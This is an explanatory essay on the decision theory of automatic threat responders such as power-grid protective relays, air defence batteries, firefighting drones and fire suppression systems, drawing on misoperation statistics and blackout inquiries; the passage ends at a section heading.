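# When automatic systems should act without confirmation, given decoys and spoofed triggers

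## What automatic responders decide and what a wrong decision costs

A responder is a system that detects a threat and acts on it physically, with or without a person's approval. For example, a protective relay cuts the current to a damaged power line, an air defence battery fires an interceptor at an incoming missile, and a drone drops water on a fire that has just started. Responders often act before a person could look at the trigger, which is the sensor evidence they act on. Sometimes there is no real threat behind the trigger, and then the relay can black out a town, the battery can shoot at a friendly aircraft, or the drone can drop water on people when there is no fire.

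Designers have four broad options when a trigger may be false. They can let the responder act on the first credible trigger, make it wait for a second machine check, or make it wait for a human decision. They can also accept that the evidence will often be poor and ensure that mistaken actions do little harm. The same calculation applies to all four options, which differ mainly in the numbers used.

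### Three ambiguous signals

The first example is a firefighting drone whose thermal camera registers a hot spot among trees. The spot may be a wildfire a few minutes old or a barbecue. A barbecue lit to cook sausages is an innocent look-alike, but one lit to draw the drone is a decoy, meaning a real object or event made to look like a threat. *How to win an XPRIZE* (Mouallem, 2026) reports that the organisers of a 2026 wildfire competition in Alaska used barbecues and campfires as decoys. The thermal camera cannot distinguish a decoy barbecue from an innocent one, because both give off the same heat and differ only in why somebody lit them.

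When an unidentified track appears on an air defence battery's radar, the crew can query the aircraft through identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken set will not answer either. The track may also be a decoy, such as a drone without a warhead, or there may be nothing there at all. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) lists "ghosts", fictitious targets that appeared on operators' displays, among the troubles of the American Patriot system.

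The relay has the least information to act on. It measures currents and voltages, and opens a circuit breaker when they suggest a fault, such as a short circuit. But current also rises under heavy demand, and a transformer draws a brief surge, called inrush, whenever an operator switches it on. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021) describes a common design, the differential relay, which compares the currents at the terminals of the equipment it protects and trips if they don't balance. A "restraint" feature keeps it from tripping on inrush or on small mismatches under heavy load. If the restraint fails, the relay can trip on a healthy transformer.

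A relay is also vulnerable to a spoofed trigger, a forged signal or measurement that indicates a threat where there is none. Many modern relays receive some of their measurements over a digital network, where an intruder may be able to alter them. *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays* (2026) states that the existing logic of transformer differential relays cannot distinguish the measurements of a real fault from manipulated ones. One defence is to check whether the measurements are physically consistent. In *An AI-Based Supervisory Measurement Integrity Validation Layer for Cyber-Resilient AC/DC Protection*, El-Saadany and Kundur (2026) observe that forged currents can trip a relay even though they change over time in a way that no real fault would produce. Their scheme passes short windows of the measured currents through a neural network trained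 to detect this inconsistency, and in tests with a real-time simulator it ran fast enough for protection work.

False triggers, which have no real threat behind them, can come from accidents, decoys or spoofing, and these need different remedies. Accidental triggers come from harmless look-alikes, which occur at a natural rate and which engineers can study and filter out. A decoy is physically present, so a second sensor that measures the same property as the first will also detect it. A spoofed trigger exists only in the data, so an independent sensor that the spoofer has not reached will not register it. People who use decoys or spoofing can also watch what works and send more of it.

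A real threat can also look harmless. When a power line breaks and falls on dry ground, it can start a wildfire by arcing while very little current flows. *A Novel Open Phase Detection Method with Synchronized Phasors for Distribution Systems* (2026) explains that protection based on current is generally not sensitive enough to detect this, and that utilities would ideally cut the power within a second, before the wire lands. *Recursive-ARX for Grid-Edge Fault Detection* (2025) adds that such a fault may draw less than the line's normal maximum current and can be difficult to distinguish from a large increase in load. Because a harmless inrush of current can also resemble a fault, an engineer who raises a relay's trip level to prevent false trips will cause it to miss more dangerous faults.

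### Four outcomes and a threshold

Whatever the signal, the decision has four possible outcomes.

| | The threat is real | There is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **The responder acts in time** | Harm averted | Mistaken action, at cost F |
| **It does not act, or acts too late** | Missed threat, at cost M | Nothing lost |

Every responder has a time budget, which runs from the first usable evidence to the moment when action no longer helps. A correct decision made after that moment counts as a miss.

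In grid engineering, a relay's dependability is the likelihood that it trips when it should, and its security is the likelihood that it does not trip when it should not. Security here does not mean protection against hackers. A failure of either kind is called a misoperation. According to Barnes and colleagues, most unwanted trips result from a bias towards dependability. Some of that bias is built into the design of protection schemes. In one common scheme, the relays at the two ends of a line trip unless a blocking message arrives from the other end, so if the communication link fails, they disconnect the line even when the fault is elsewhere.

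How strong should such a bias be? Let p be the probability, on all the evidence so far, that the threat is real. Let M be the harm of a missed threat and F the harm of a mistaken action, in the same units. A responder that acts pays F whenever the threat turns out to be false, so its expected cost is (1−p)F. A responder that holds back pays M whenever the threat is real, an expected cost of pM. Acting is the cheaper course when (1−p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to

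p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the probability above which the responder should act. If M is 100 and F is 20, this threshold is 20/120, or about 17%.

The rule is a standard result of statistical decision theory. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives it for any decision between two classes and shows that it can be right to act as if a threat were real when it probably is not. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment although the payment is most likely legitimate. Only the ratio of M to F matters, because multiplying both by the same factor changes no decision. Whoever sets the values therefore only has to judge how many needless water drops would be as bad as one burnt village.

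Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. For example, an interceptor is used up whether it destroys a real missile or hits nothing, so if its price counts towards F, it must also count against a successful interception. The simple formula assumes that timely action averts all the harm and costs nothing when it succeeds. If some harm remains after timely action, it must be subtracted from M. If the drone's water saves only 60 of the 100 units at stake, the threshold rises from 17% to 20/80, or 25%, so a less effective response requires stronger evidence. The remaining calculations keep the simple formula's assumptions.

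When a miss would do far more harm than a mistaken launch, the threshold becomes very low. For a Patriot battery, Bertuccelli suggests that failing to launch could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. With values of 1,000 and 10, the threshold is about 1%, so a crew should fire even at a track that is 98% likely to be harmless. But this result compares something close to the worst possible miss with a typical mistaken launch. The threshold should vary with what the track could be. M is far smaller for a track that could only be a single enemy aircraft than for one that could be a missile with a chemical warhead, so the aircraft's threshold should be higher.

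Doctors have gone further than most in trying to put numbers on M and F, because they often have to treat before a diagnosis is certain. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews the few attempts to estimate the threshold for treating tuberculosis, using a version of the rule that Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought into medicine. One South African study inferred the threshold from clinicians' choices in invented cases. For hospital patients with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, it was 79.6% if the patient was stable and 3.4% if the patient was unstable. The suspected disease was the same, but wrongly waiting to treat it would do more harm to an unstable patient.

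The review also found that clinicians who were asked for their threshold put it between 20% and 50%, while calculations from the harms of the disease and of the treatment gave 2% to 3%. de Rooij and colleagues offer several explanations, including that doctors weigh a death they cause more heavily than a death they allow. That may be a bias, or it may reflect a real harm that the calculation leaves out. Either way, an official who sets a responder's threshold by intuition could set it ten times higher than their own estimates of harm would justify.

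### Why most alarms are false when threats are rare

The probability p that an alarm is real is easy to confuse with the detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 99% of real threats and 1% of harmless signals, and one signal in 1,000 is real. Out of 100,000 signals, 100 are real, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, so p is about 9%.

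People who neglect this commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the point to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them traces of an attack. For two in three alarms to be real, a detector that caught every trace would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. If it caught only 70% of the traces at the same false alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be real. The inputs are Axelsson's assumptions, not measurements, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. When threats are rare, raising the hit rate makes an alarm only slightly more credible, while lowering the false alarm rate makes it much more so.

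The probability p that an alarm is right depends on how common real signals are, so a value measured in one place may not hold in another. Suppose a detector catches 99% of real signals and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. On a test range where half the signals are real, its alarms are right 99% of the time. In the field, where one signal in 1,000 is real, they are right 9% of the time. Elkan proves a formula for converting one figure into the other, but it assumes that real signals look the same in both places and that harmless ones do too, which stops being true when an adversary builds more convincing decoys.

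With M at 100 and F at 20, a responder should not act on an alarm that is 9% likely to be real. The alarm falls short of the 17% threshold, and acting has an expected loss of 18.2, compared with 9 for holding back. With the rough Patriot figures, the same alarm is well above the 1% threshold, so the responder should act. But a responder that ignores its alarms might as well not have a detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in network security, where acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring signals makes the system useless. It proposes policies built around a waiting time, which lets the responder collect more evidence before deciding.

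### When confirmation pays

Confirmation is any further check, by machine or person, required between trigger and action. It takes up some of the time available to respond, which analysts were slow to account for. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a criterion for choosing between a person and a machine based on their rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of each outcome, and the prior probability of a failure. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002), in *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation*, pointed out that this analysis considered only accuracy, although response speed also matters in many systems.

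Three more quantities bring time in. Let d be the share of M that is lost by waiting for the check. Let h be the chance that the check confirms a real threat, and f the chance that it passes a false one. If the threat is real, the check confirms it with probability h, and the responder then acts late and loses dM. With probability 1−h the check wrongly rejects the threat, and the whole of M is lost. If the threat is false, the responder pays F only when the check lets it through. The two policies therefore compare as follows:

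Acting at once costs (1−p)F

Confirming first costs pM[1 − h(1−d)] + (1−p)fF

An illustration, with invented numbers, shows how easily the answer flips. Let p be 0.5, M 100, F 20 and h 0.95.

| Policy | d | f | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | – | – | 50 |
| Act at once | – | – | 10 |
| Confirm first, quick check | 0.1 | 0.05 | 7.75 |
| Confirm first, slow check | 0.3 | 0.05 | 17.25 |
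| Confirm first, quick check that an adversary can fool | 0.1 | 0.6 | 13.25 |

A quick check that an adversary cannot fool is worth having. An equally accurate but slow check is worse than no check. The quick check that an adversary can fool is also worse than no check, because the responder loses time and gets little protection. With these values, confirmation stops being worthwhile once the loss from waiting exceeds about 15% of M or, at d = 0.1, once f exceeds 0.275. Even an infallible check would not be worth waiting for if that loss exceeded 20% of M.

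Of the quick check's total loss of 7.75, 4.75 comes from delay against real threats, 2.5 from real threats that the check wrongly rejects, and 0.5 from false threats that slip through. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from responding to real threats late or not at all, although people usually argue for confirmation by pointing to the false triggers it stops.

The value of a check also depends on how doubtful the case was beforehand. In medicine, de Rooij and colleagues show that a test is useful only when the probability of disease lies between two limits. Below the lower limit, even a positive result would not justify treatment. Above the upper limit, even a negative result would not justify withholding it. Their formulas have no term for delay, but d is easy to add. In the illustration, the quick check is worth running when p is between about 1% and 57%, and the slow check only up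 to 36%. When an adversary can fool the quick check, its useful range shrinks to between 12% and 36%. A good check can reduce the expected loss even when a threat is rare. For the 9% alarm, the expected loss is about 2.2 if the system confirms first, 9 if it ignores the alarm and 18.2 if it acts at once.

In practice d is rarely fixed. It may stay near zero for a while and then jump to 1. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes an analysis of such a case, a possibly false engine-failure alert during an aircraft's take-off run. Below a certain speed the pilot should abort, and above it the aircraft must fly. Near that speed the pilot has a second or two to recognise the alert, judge it and begin to brake. Inagaki compared the expected losses and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make the final decision. Well below the critical speed, the pilot should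 decide. Almost at that speed, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate. In between, the choice depends on the situation. The result suggests that when a responder's time budget varies from one event to the next, the choice of whether the human or the machine decides should vary too.

Estimating h and f takes care because they describe how the check behaves on signals that have already set off the trigger. A camera that rejects 95% of harmless scenes picked at random may reject very few of the harmless scenes that fooled the first sensor, particularly if it responds to the same feature. Both values also depend on what happens if the operator does nothing. On the scale of automation that Inagaki reproduces from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, a computer may act only if a person approves, or it may act unless a person objects within a set time. A distracted operator who does nothing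 will prevent the response to a real threat under the first arrangement and allow the response to a false one under the second.

Each dispute about responders concerns particular terms in these formulas. Those who would act on the first credible trigger believe that M is much larger than F and that d rises quickly. Supporters of a second machine check expect d and f to be small, and the dispute about forgery is over whether f stays small when someone tries to raise it. The case for a human decision depends on people achieving a better h and f than machines within a d that the threat allows. Experiments can test whether people catch false triggers in the time available.

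Making mistaken actions less harmful lowers only F. If F falls from 20 to 5 in the illustration, acting at once has an expected loss of 2.5, compared with nearly 7.4 for the quick check, so the check is no longer worth its delay. The gain is smaller if the less harmful action is also less effective, because acting then prevents less than the full loss M.

If a low threshold invites decoys, they would lower p and increase the number of times a responder has to decide. Suppose one real threat arrives alongside one innocent look-alike, and an adversary adds eight decoys. The probability that any given signal is real falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the total cost of acting on every signal rises from 20 to 180. The formulas don't predict whether an adversary will send decoys, which depends on what a decoy costs to send and what the adversary can learn about the threshold. Tests with decoys can measure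 h and f, but only for the decoys the testers thought of. They can't measure p, which depends on where the responder will work, or determine how many mistaken actions are as bad as one missed threat.

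## The case for acting on the first credible trigger

The best case for acting without confirmation comes from the power grid. Relays on the high-voltage network of western North America trip about 4,000 times a year, and nobody approves the trips in advance. Engineers defend this by arguing from physics that waiting would be disastrous, and from recorded error rates that a relay's evidence is nearly always good.

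### How a relay detects a fault

Long transmission lines commonly have a distance relay at each end. Instrument transformers scale the line's current and voltage down to levels that electronics can handle. The relay samples both many times in each alternating-current cycle, which lasts 16.7 milliseconds in North America and 20 in Europe.

The relay then divides the voltage by the current. The result, called the apparent impedance, drops sharply in a short circuit because the current surges while the voltage collapses. It also shows roughly where the fault is, since a wire's impedance grows with its length. On a hypothetical 345-kilovolt line with a total impedance of 30 ohms, the relay calculates about 199 ohms in ordinary use, with 1,000 amperes flowing, and about 15 ohms for a short circuit halfway along the line.

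Engineers divide the relay's reach into zones. Zone 1 usually covers about the first 80% of the line, and a fault there trips the breaker with no deliberate delay. Zone 1 stops short of the far end so that a small measuring error does not make the relay trip for a fault on the next line. Zone 2 reaches a little past the end, and the relay waits about a third of a second before tripping for a fault there. Zone 3 reaches further, with a wait of a second or more. The outer zones are backups, and the wait gives a closer relay time to clear the fault first.

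Once the impedance falls inside zone 1, the relay energises the breaker's trip coil. The contacts separate, and the breaker extinguishes the arc between them as the current passes through zero, which happens twice per cycle. The relay typically takes one or two cycles and the breaker two or three, so together they typically clear the fault in 50 to 80 milliseconds. A person needs about 200 milliseconds just to press a button when an expected light comes on.

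The hurry is mostly on account of the generators. A short circuit next to a power station stops power from getting out, but the turbine keeps pushing, so the rotor speeds up and moves ahead of the rest of the grid. If no power gets out at all, the angle it gains, in radians, is

(2πf × P / 4H) × t²

Here f is the grid's frequency, P is the turbine's power as a fraction of the generator's rating, t is the duration of the fault in seconds, and H is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machine could supply its full output. For a fully loaded 60-hertz generator with an H of 4, a five-cycle fault moves the rotor ahead by about 9 degrees, and a quarter-second fault moves it ahead by about 84 degrees. Because the rotor was already ahead before the fault, the grid may be unable to pull it back into step after the longer fault.

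In the cost formulas, d is the share of the harm that waiting causes. It is small for the first tenth of a second but can be close to 1 by the third tenth, which is too soon for a person to check the trigger.

### Time budgets in other fields

Other responders have more time. The missile figures below are simple calculations from assumed speeds and distances. The wildfire figure is the time limit XPRIZE set for autonomous firefighting systems when it launched its wildfire competition in 2023.

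| Threat | Time budget | How the loss from waiting grows |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit near a power station | 0.1 to 0.3 seconds | Small, then nearly total once generators fall out of step |
| Sea-skimming missile approaching a ship | 30 to 90 seconds from the radar horizon, 2 to 5 seconds within range of a close-in gun | Each second costs a chance to fire, and after the last one the loss is total |
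| Ballistic missile fired from 300 km away | About 4 minutes from launch, about 1 minute from detection at 100 km | Small until the last moment at which an interceptor can still reach the missile |
| Wildfire that has just started | About 10 minutes | Steady growth, then a jump once the fire is too big for the water available |

The ship's figures are based on a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile flying at 5 metres, which the radar can first detect about 28 km away. A missile just below the speed of sound covers that distance in 90 seconds, and one at nearly three times the speed of sound in 30. The gun has an effective range of perhaps 1.5 km, so it can engage the missile only in the last few seconds. A crew can therefore decide during the approach whether to let the gun fire, but cannot approve each burst.

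For the ballistic missile, the interceptor's flight takes up part of the minute, which leaves time for a short check but not for a discussion. Delay does the least harm in the case of the fire. If the fire spreads in all directions at 10 metres a minute, it covers about 0.8 hectares after five minutes and 1.1 after six. A drone that spends the sixth minute checking with a second camera faces a fire 44% larger, which it may still be able to put out.

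The argument from speed is very strong for relays and for a ship's gun in the last seconds of an attack, but much weaker for a firefighting drone. Anyone who wants a drone to drop water on the first hot spot it detects has to show that hot spots are usually wildfires or that needless drops do little harm.

### Why engineers favour dependability

Relay designers have generally put dependability (tripping when needed) ahead of security (not tripping when not needed). They often install two sets of relays on an important line and let either one trip it, and they add the backup zones in case both fail. Each addition makes a missed fault less likely but an unneeded trip more likely.

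Tripping a line at the first credible sign of a fault made sense as long as the network had spare paths. Grid operators try to keep the system able to survive the loss of any single line, transformer or generator, which they call N-1 security. If one line trips for no reason, the power takes another route and customers may notice nothing. Automatic reclosing often restores the line within seconds. F, the harm of a mistaken action, is then tiny compared with M, the harm of a missed threat. If M is 100 and F is 1, the relay should trip whenever a fault is more than about 1% likely. But F rises when the other lines are full, because the same unneeded trip could then start a blackout, and the relay's settings usually stay the same.

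Guarding against unneeded trips can also delay a needed one, as happened in one transformer fault. In slides issued with Teafatiller's *Why Are We Here?* (2026), engineers from the relay manufacturer SEL and the power company MATEP describe arcing inside the mechanism that adjusts a transformer's voltage. The transformer's relay had a feature that blocks tripping when the current contains the harmonics typical of inrush. The arcing also produced harmonics, so the feature delayed the trip while the fault continued. The engineers later replayed the recorded currents into a relay with a more sensitive measurement, which operated four cycles before the ordinary one. It is unclear how much damage a trip four cycles sooner would have prevented, but the repair required new parts, cables and oil.

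### How often relays err

North American grid companies report every misoperation to NERC, which sets the continent's reliability standards. The usual measure is the number of misoperations divided by the number of times protection systems operated. For the western grid, the *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) from WECC, the regional body that oversees reliability there, gives a rate of 4.55%, the lowest in five years, with 214 misoperations. For the ReliabilityFirst region, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic and the Great Lakes, Teafatiller counts 133 misoperations in 1,843 operations, or 7.22%, in *ReliabilityFirst 2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*. In *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, Bernhagen reports a rate of nearly 6% for the middle of the continent and expected a similar figure for 2025.

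The 2025 figures for the western grid come from WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard Quarter 1 — 2025* (2025) and the editions for Quarter 2 (2025), Quarter 3 (2026) and Quarter 4 (2026).

| Quarter of 2025 | Operations | Misoperations | Rate | Failed or slow trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 788 | 37 | 4.7% | At most 1 |
| Second | 860 | 41 | 4.8% | 2 |
| Third | 1,208 | 41 | 3.4% | At least 3 |
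| Fourth | 1,223 | 53 | 4.3% | At least 6 |
| Year | 4,079 | 172 | 4.2% | About 12 |

More than nine in ten of the errors were thus unneeded trips, as expected from a preference for dependability. The misoperation rate is a rough guide to quality because it also depends on the weather. WECC notes that the third quarter's record low rate came from an unusually high number of operations, and that other quarters have had fewer misoperations. Teafatiller reports that the rate in the ReliabilityFirst region has stayed roughly constant since 2022.

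Failures to trip are rarer but worse, because the fault stays on the system for longer and relays further away have to clear it. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) describes a 2024 case in which protection failed to disconnect a generator during a fault because staff had made a mistake when they last worked on the equipment. The case scored 0.94 out of 1 on NERC's impact scale, which estimates severity from the voltage, the type of equipment and the kind and cause of error, not from the damage that followed.

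These figures support the engineers' second claim. If about 4% of operations are unneeded, a trip is right about 96% of the time, far above the 9% in the earlier rare-threat example. At 96%, acting at once is better unless a mistaken trip does more than 24 times as much harm as a missed fault. Even the quick check in the earlier illustration was worth its delay only when the threat was less than 57% likely.

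The 96% may be far too high for a grid already under strain, because it is an average over a whole year in which lightning and trees cause many of the trips. The reporting system's ten causes also don't include forged measurements, so the rates describe accidents and are weak evidence about a relay under attack.

Incorrect settings caused 41% of misoperations in the west in 2024, more than any other cause, followed by relay failures at 14%. WECC attributes 57% of the total to human error. In the ReliabilityFirst region, relay failures were the most common cause with 29 cases, followed by incorrect settings with 23, and human error accounted for 39%. By 2025 incorrect settings had become the most common cause there as well. A NERC working group planned to publish a more detailed yearly analysis of individual misoperations by the end of 2026 (NERC, 2026).

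Many of these errors begin as hidden failures, which are defects that have no effect until some other disturbance causes the relay to disconnect something that should have stayed in service. ReliabilityFirst lists typical mistakes staff leave after construction or maintenance: open test switches, wiring errors, and settings entered in the wrong relay. A line can run for years with such a defect until a fault occurs nearby and the network loses the healthy line just after the faulty one. Engineers may have planned for the loss of either line but not both.

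### How trips spread

The main objection to relays that act at once is that one mistake can cause others. When a relay trips a line by mistake, the line's power moves to other lines, raising their currents and lowering their voltages. The relays on those lines then measure something closer to a fault and may trip by mistake too.

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 is the classic case. According to the joint US–Canadian inquiry's final report of April 2004, it began in northern Ohio, where three 345-kilovolt lines sagged into overgrown trees within about 40 minutes. Those were real short circuits, and the relays were right to disconnect the lines. The remaining lines then took on more power, and at 4:06 p.m. a relay tripped another 345-kilovolt line, Sammis–Star. That line had no fault, but its current was so high and its voltage so low that the apparent impedance had fallen within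 the relay's zone 3.

On the invented line, the apparent impedance falls from 199 ohms to about 56 at 3,000 amperes and 85% of normal voltage. If zone 3 is set to reach 60 ohms at that phase angle to cover faults on a long neighbouring line, the relay will trip as if the overload were a distant fault.

After the Sammis–Star line tripped, the cascade ran out of control. Within about seven minutes it had cut power to most of the blackout area, which was home to some 50 million people. The inquiry concluded that relays with long-reaching zones greatly widened and accelerated the blackout, though they did not cause it. Most of these relays operated as set, but tripping an overloaded line within seconds was the wrong response, since a line can usually carry an overload for minutes while operators reduce the flow.

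In Brazil, on 15 August 2023, a logic error in a protection scheme tripped a healthy 500-kilovolt line, according to slides by the SEL engineer Ricardo Abboud issued with Teafatiller's. The voltage sagged, and 530 milliseconds later another scheme disconnected four more lines. Power then swung back and forth across the network so quickly that relays designed to detect such swings could treat them as faults. Automatic schemes eventually cut off 31% of the country's demand to save the rest. The grid should have survived the loss of one line, but the national operator found that wind and solar farms had supported the voltage far less than its models predicted.

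The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was the first in Europe to spread through excess voltage. The official inquiry's findings are in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Voltages rose quickly after 12:32. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts were lost at 12:33:16 and 928 more within the next two seconds. The generators had been absorbing reactive power, the part of the flow that governs voltage, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and tripped more of them. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links with France and Morocco.

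Some of these disconnections should not have happened. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the inquiry's report, explains that some plants had trip levels below the voltage they were required to withstand. Others tripped instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, called for a review of settings to prevent incorrect disconnections, though it was running the system that day and had an interest in who was blamed.

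Other plants followed the rules, which left almost no margin. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, reports that most wind and solar plants on that network would trip after about a second at about 1.11 times the nominal voltage, or 444 kilovolts, which is 9 above the upper limit. A plant that disconnected at that voltage was protecting its equipment from a real overvoltage, but it made matters worse for everyone else.

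The automatic schemes that cut off customers in an emergency also worked as designed, but engineers had built them for a shortage of generation, which makes frequency fall. Cutting demand does not correct high voltage, so it could not stop the cascade.

### The engineers' reply

Supporters of fast tripping blame these blackouts on incorrect relay settings. They want to correct the settings rather than add a confirmation step, because confirmation would slow the response to every real fault.

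That is largely what happened after 2003. NERC told the owners of major lines to set their relays not to trip at or below 150% of the line's emergency rating, even with the voltage down to 85%, and a version of the rule later became a mandatory standard. If the invented line has an emergency rating of 2,000 amperes, its relay must not trip at currents up to 3,000 amperes, so zone 3 must reach less than 56 ohms at that phase angle. The overload that tripped the line before would no longer trip it. A short circuit on the line itself still measures 30 ohms or less, so the relay clears it as fast as before. However, the shorter backup reach may miss some distant faults on a neighbouring line.

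The Iberian inquiry's voluntary recommendations follow the same approach. It recommends that grid operators check that plants' trip levels match what the system needs, and that they investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation before a faulty setting can contribute to a blackout. It also recommends that Spain keep its 400-kilovolt network at or below 420 kilovolts, which would restore a margin of about 24 kilovolts below the typical trip level EPRI describes.

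The inquiry also found that people had been too slow. Spain had shunt reactors, devices that lower the voltage, but operators connected them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest. Power Magazine reports that the panel recommended automatic control, even though the cascade had itself been a series of automatic actions.

WECC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026) describes a power outage in November 2025 that happened too fast for anyone to intervene. The utility PacifiCorp was taking a 500-kilovolt line out of service for planned work. An automatic scheme normally disconnected wind farms if that line was lost, but staff had effectively turned it off by raising the level at which it armed, to keep it from acting during the switching. The voltage collapsed as soon as the line opened, and within 623 milliseconds another 14 lines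 had tripped and cut the area off from the western grid. About 250,000 customers lost power. WECC judged that the relays on those 14 lines had tripped correctly.

Staff had treated the planned opening as a false trigger, but losing the line affected the network in the same way whether it was planned or not. The scheme might well have prevented the collapse. A neighbouring coordinator, whose computer model still showed the scheme as armed, had found no serious problem with taking the line out. Faulty models and disabled alarms also misled the people involved, so the raised setting was only one of several causes. Still, the case shows that steps to avoid a mistaken action can lead a system to miss a threat that does much more harm.

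The reply's weakness is that it relies on correct settings. In the western grid, misoperations from incorrect settings rose from 55 in 2023 to 88 in 2024. WECC suggests that unfamiliar digital relays and the loss of experienced staff may be to blame, and recommends more peer review and training. A relay that trips without approval is still applying a decision that an engineer made months or years earlier, when they had to guess what the network would look like. If the guess is wrong, every relay with the same setting can misoperate at once.

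The engineers also accept some confirmation. A plant that waits a second to see whether the voltage stays high is checking its first measurement against later ones, and the Iberian inquiry criticised plants that did not wait. WECC recommends short delays for a similar reason, so that noise on a communication link does not trip a line. Such delays filter out brief disturbances and do little harm when the equipment can tolerate the wait. They do not help against an overload that lasts, or against a faulty sensor that repeats the same wrong reading, because the relay still relies on a single source of evidence.

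## The case for requiring a second, independent machine check

Supporters of a second machine check want a responder to have two sources of evidence before it acts, but not to wait for a person. They argue that a machine can compare two signals within milliseconds, and that sensors which fail for different reasons are seldom wrong at once. The most familiar example is the fire suppression system in a computer room.

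### Two alarms before the gas

Rooms full of delicate equipment often have a system that puts out a fire by flooding the room with gas. Smoke detectors usually control it because they react early, but they also react to dirt and dust. With cross-zone detection, the system releases the gas only after two detectors have responded. Carter (2021) writes in *Cross-Zone Detection Options for Fire Suppression Release* that this has been best practice for more than 20 years.

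Installers divide the room's detectors between two circuits, or zones, so that neighbouring detectors are on different circuits. Smoke from a real fire soon reaches detectors on both circuits, whereas one dusty or faulty detector sets off only its own. Some designers also use a different type of detector on each circuit. Ionisation detectors respond to particles too small to see, and photoelectric detectors respond to visible smoke.

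AXA XL Risk Consulting's *Extinguishing System Detection and Control* (2020), a guideline from an insurer's engineering arm, describes the sequence for a system with two detector circuits. When a detector on one circuit responds, a distinctive alarm sounds, and the system can shut down the ventilation, close the dampers and start a countdown. When a detector on the other circuit also responds, a different alarm sounds, and the system releases the gas after the countdown. The system can therefore make necessary preparations while it waits for confirmation, and those preparations do little harm if the alarm is false.

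Under the guideline, a heat detector, which responds to a fixed temperature or a rapid rise in temperature, should release the gas without a second check. Heat detectors are less sensitive than smoke detectors but much less prone to false triggers, so a second check would delay the release and prevent few of them.

American fire codes regulate the equipment and the timing. The standard for carbon dioxide systems requires a delay of at least 20 seconds to give people time to leave before the gas can suffocate them. For systems that use other gases, NFPA (2000), the association that writes these standards, required detection and release equipment to follow the general fire alarm code and have at least 24 hours of standby power. Cross-zoning is mainly a matter of good practice. Carter notes that not every system uses it, and AXA XL Risk Consulting describes it as the most common of several ways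 to verify an alarm. Others include waiting to see if the same detector reaches a higher level or still detects smoke some time later. These methods are cheaper, but a faulty detector may give the same false reading again.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose each of two detectors responds to 95% of real threats and 2% of harmless events, and that they are independent, so one is no more likely to err on an event when the other does. The chance that both respond is then the product of their separate chances, which is about 90% for a real threat (0.95 × 0.95) and 0.04% for a harmless event (0.02 × 0.02).

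If either detector can trigger the response, the system misses a threat only when both miss it, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05. It therefore catches 99.75% of threats but also responds to nearly 4% of harmless events.

A third detector allows a majority vote. If each detector responds with probability x, the chance that at least two of the three respond is

3x²(1−x) + x³

The last column of the table gives the probability that an alarm is real when one event in 1,000 is a real threat. This probability is 99.3% for x = 0.95 and 0.12% for x = 0.02.

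| Rule | Threats caught | False alarms | Alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
| Either of two | 99.75% | 3.96% | 2.5% |
| Both of two | 90.25% | 0.04% | 69% |
| Two of three | 99.3% | 0.12% | 46% |

Requiring both detectors to agree makes an alarm far more credible, but it raises the share of threats missed from 5% to nearly 10%. That figure overstates the loss in a computer room, because a fire that only one detector has picked up usually grows until another detects it too, so the alarm is only delayed. A missile or a short circuit may do its damage before the second detector triggers.

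Two-of-three voting misses fewer threats and raises fewer false alarms than the single detector, but it needs two more detectors. With the earlier costs of 100 for a missed threat and 20 for a mistaken action, and no loss from delay, it also has a lower expected cost than requiring both of two detectors to agree, unless fewer than about one event in 580 is a real threat. When threats are rarer than that, its false alarm rate of 0.12% is still high enough to justify the stricter rule.

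### Relays that vote

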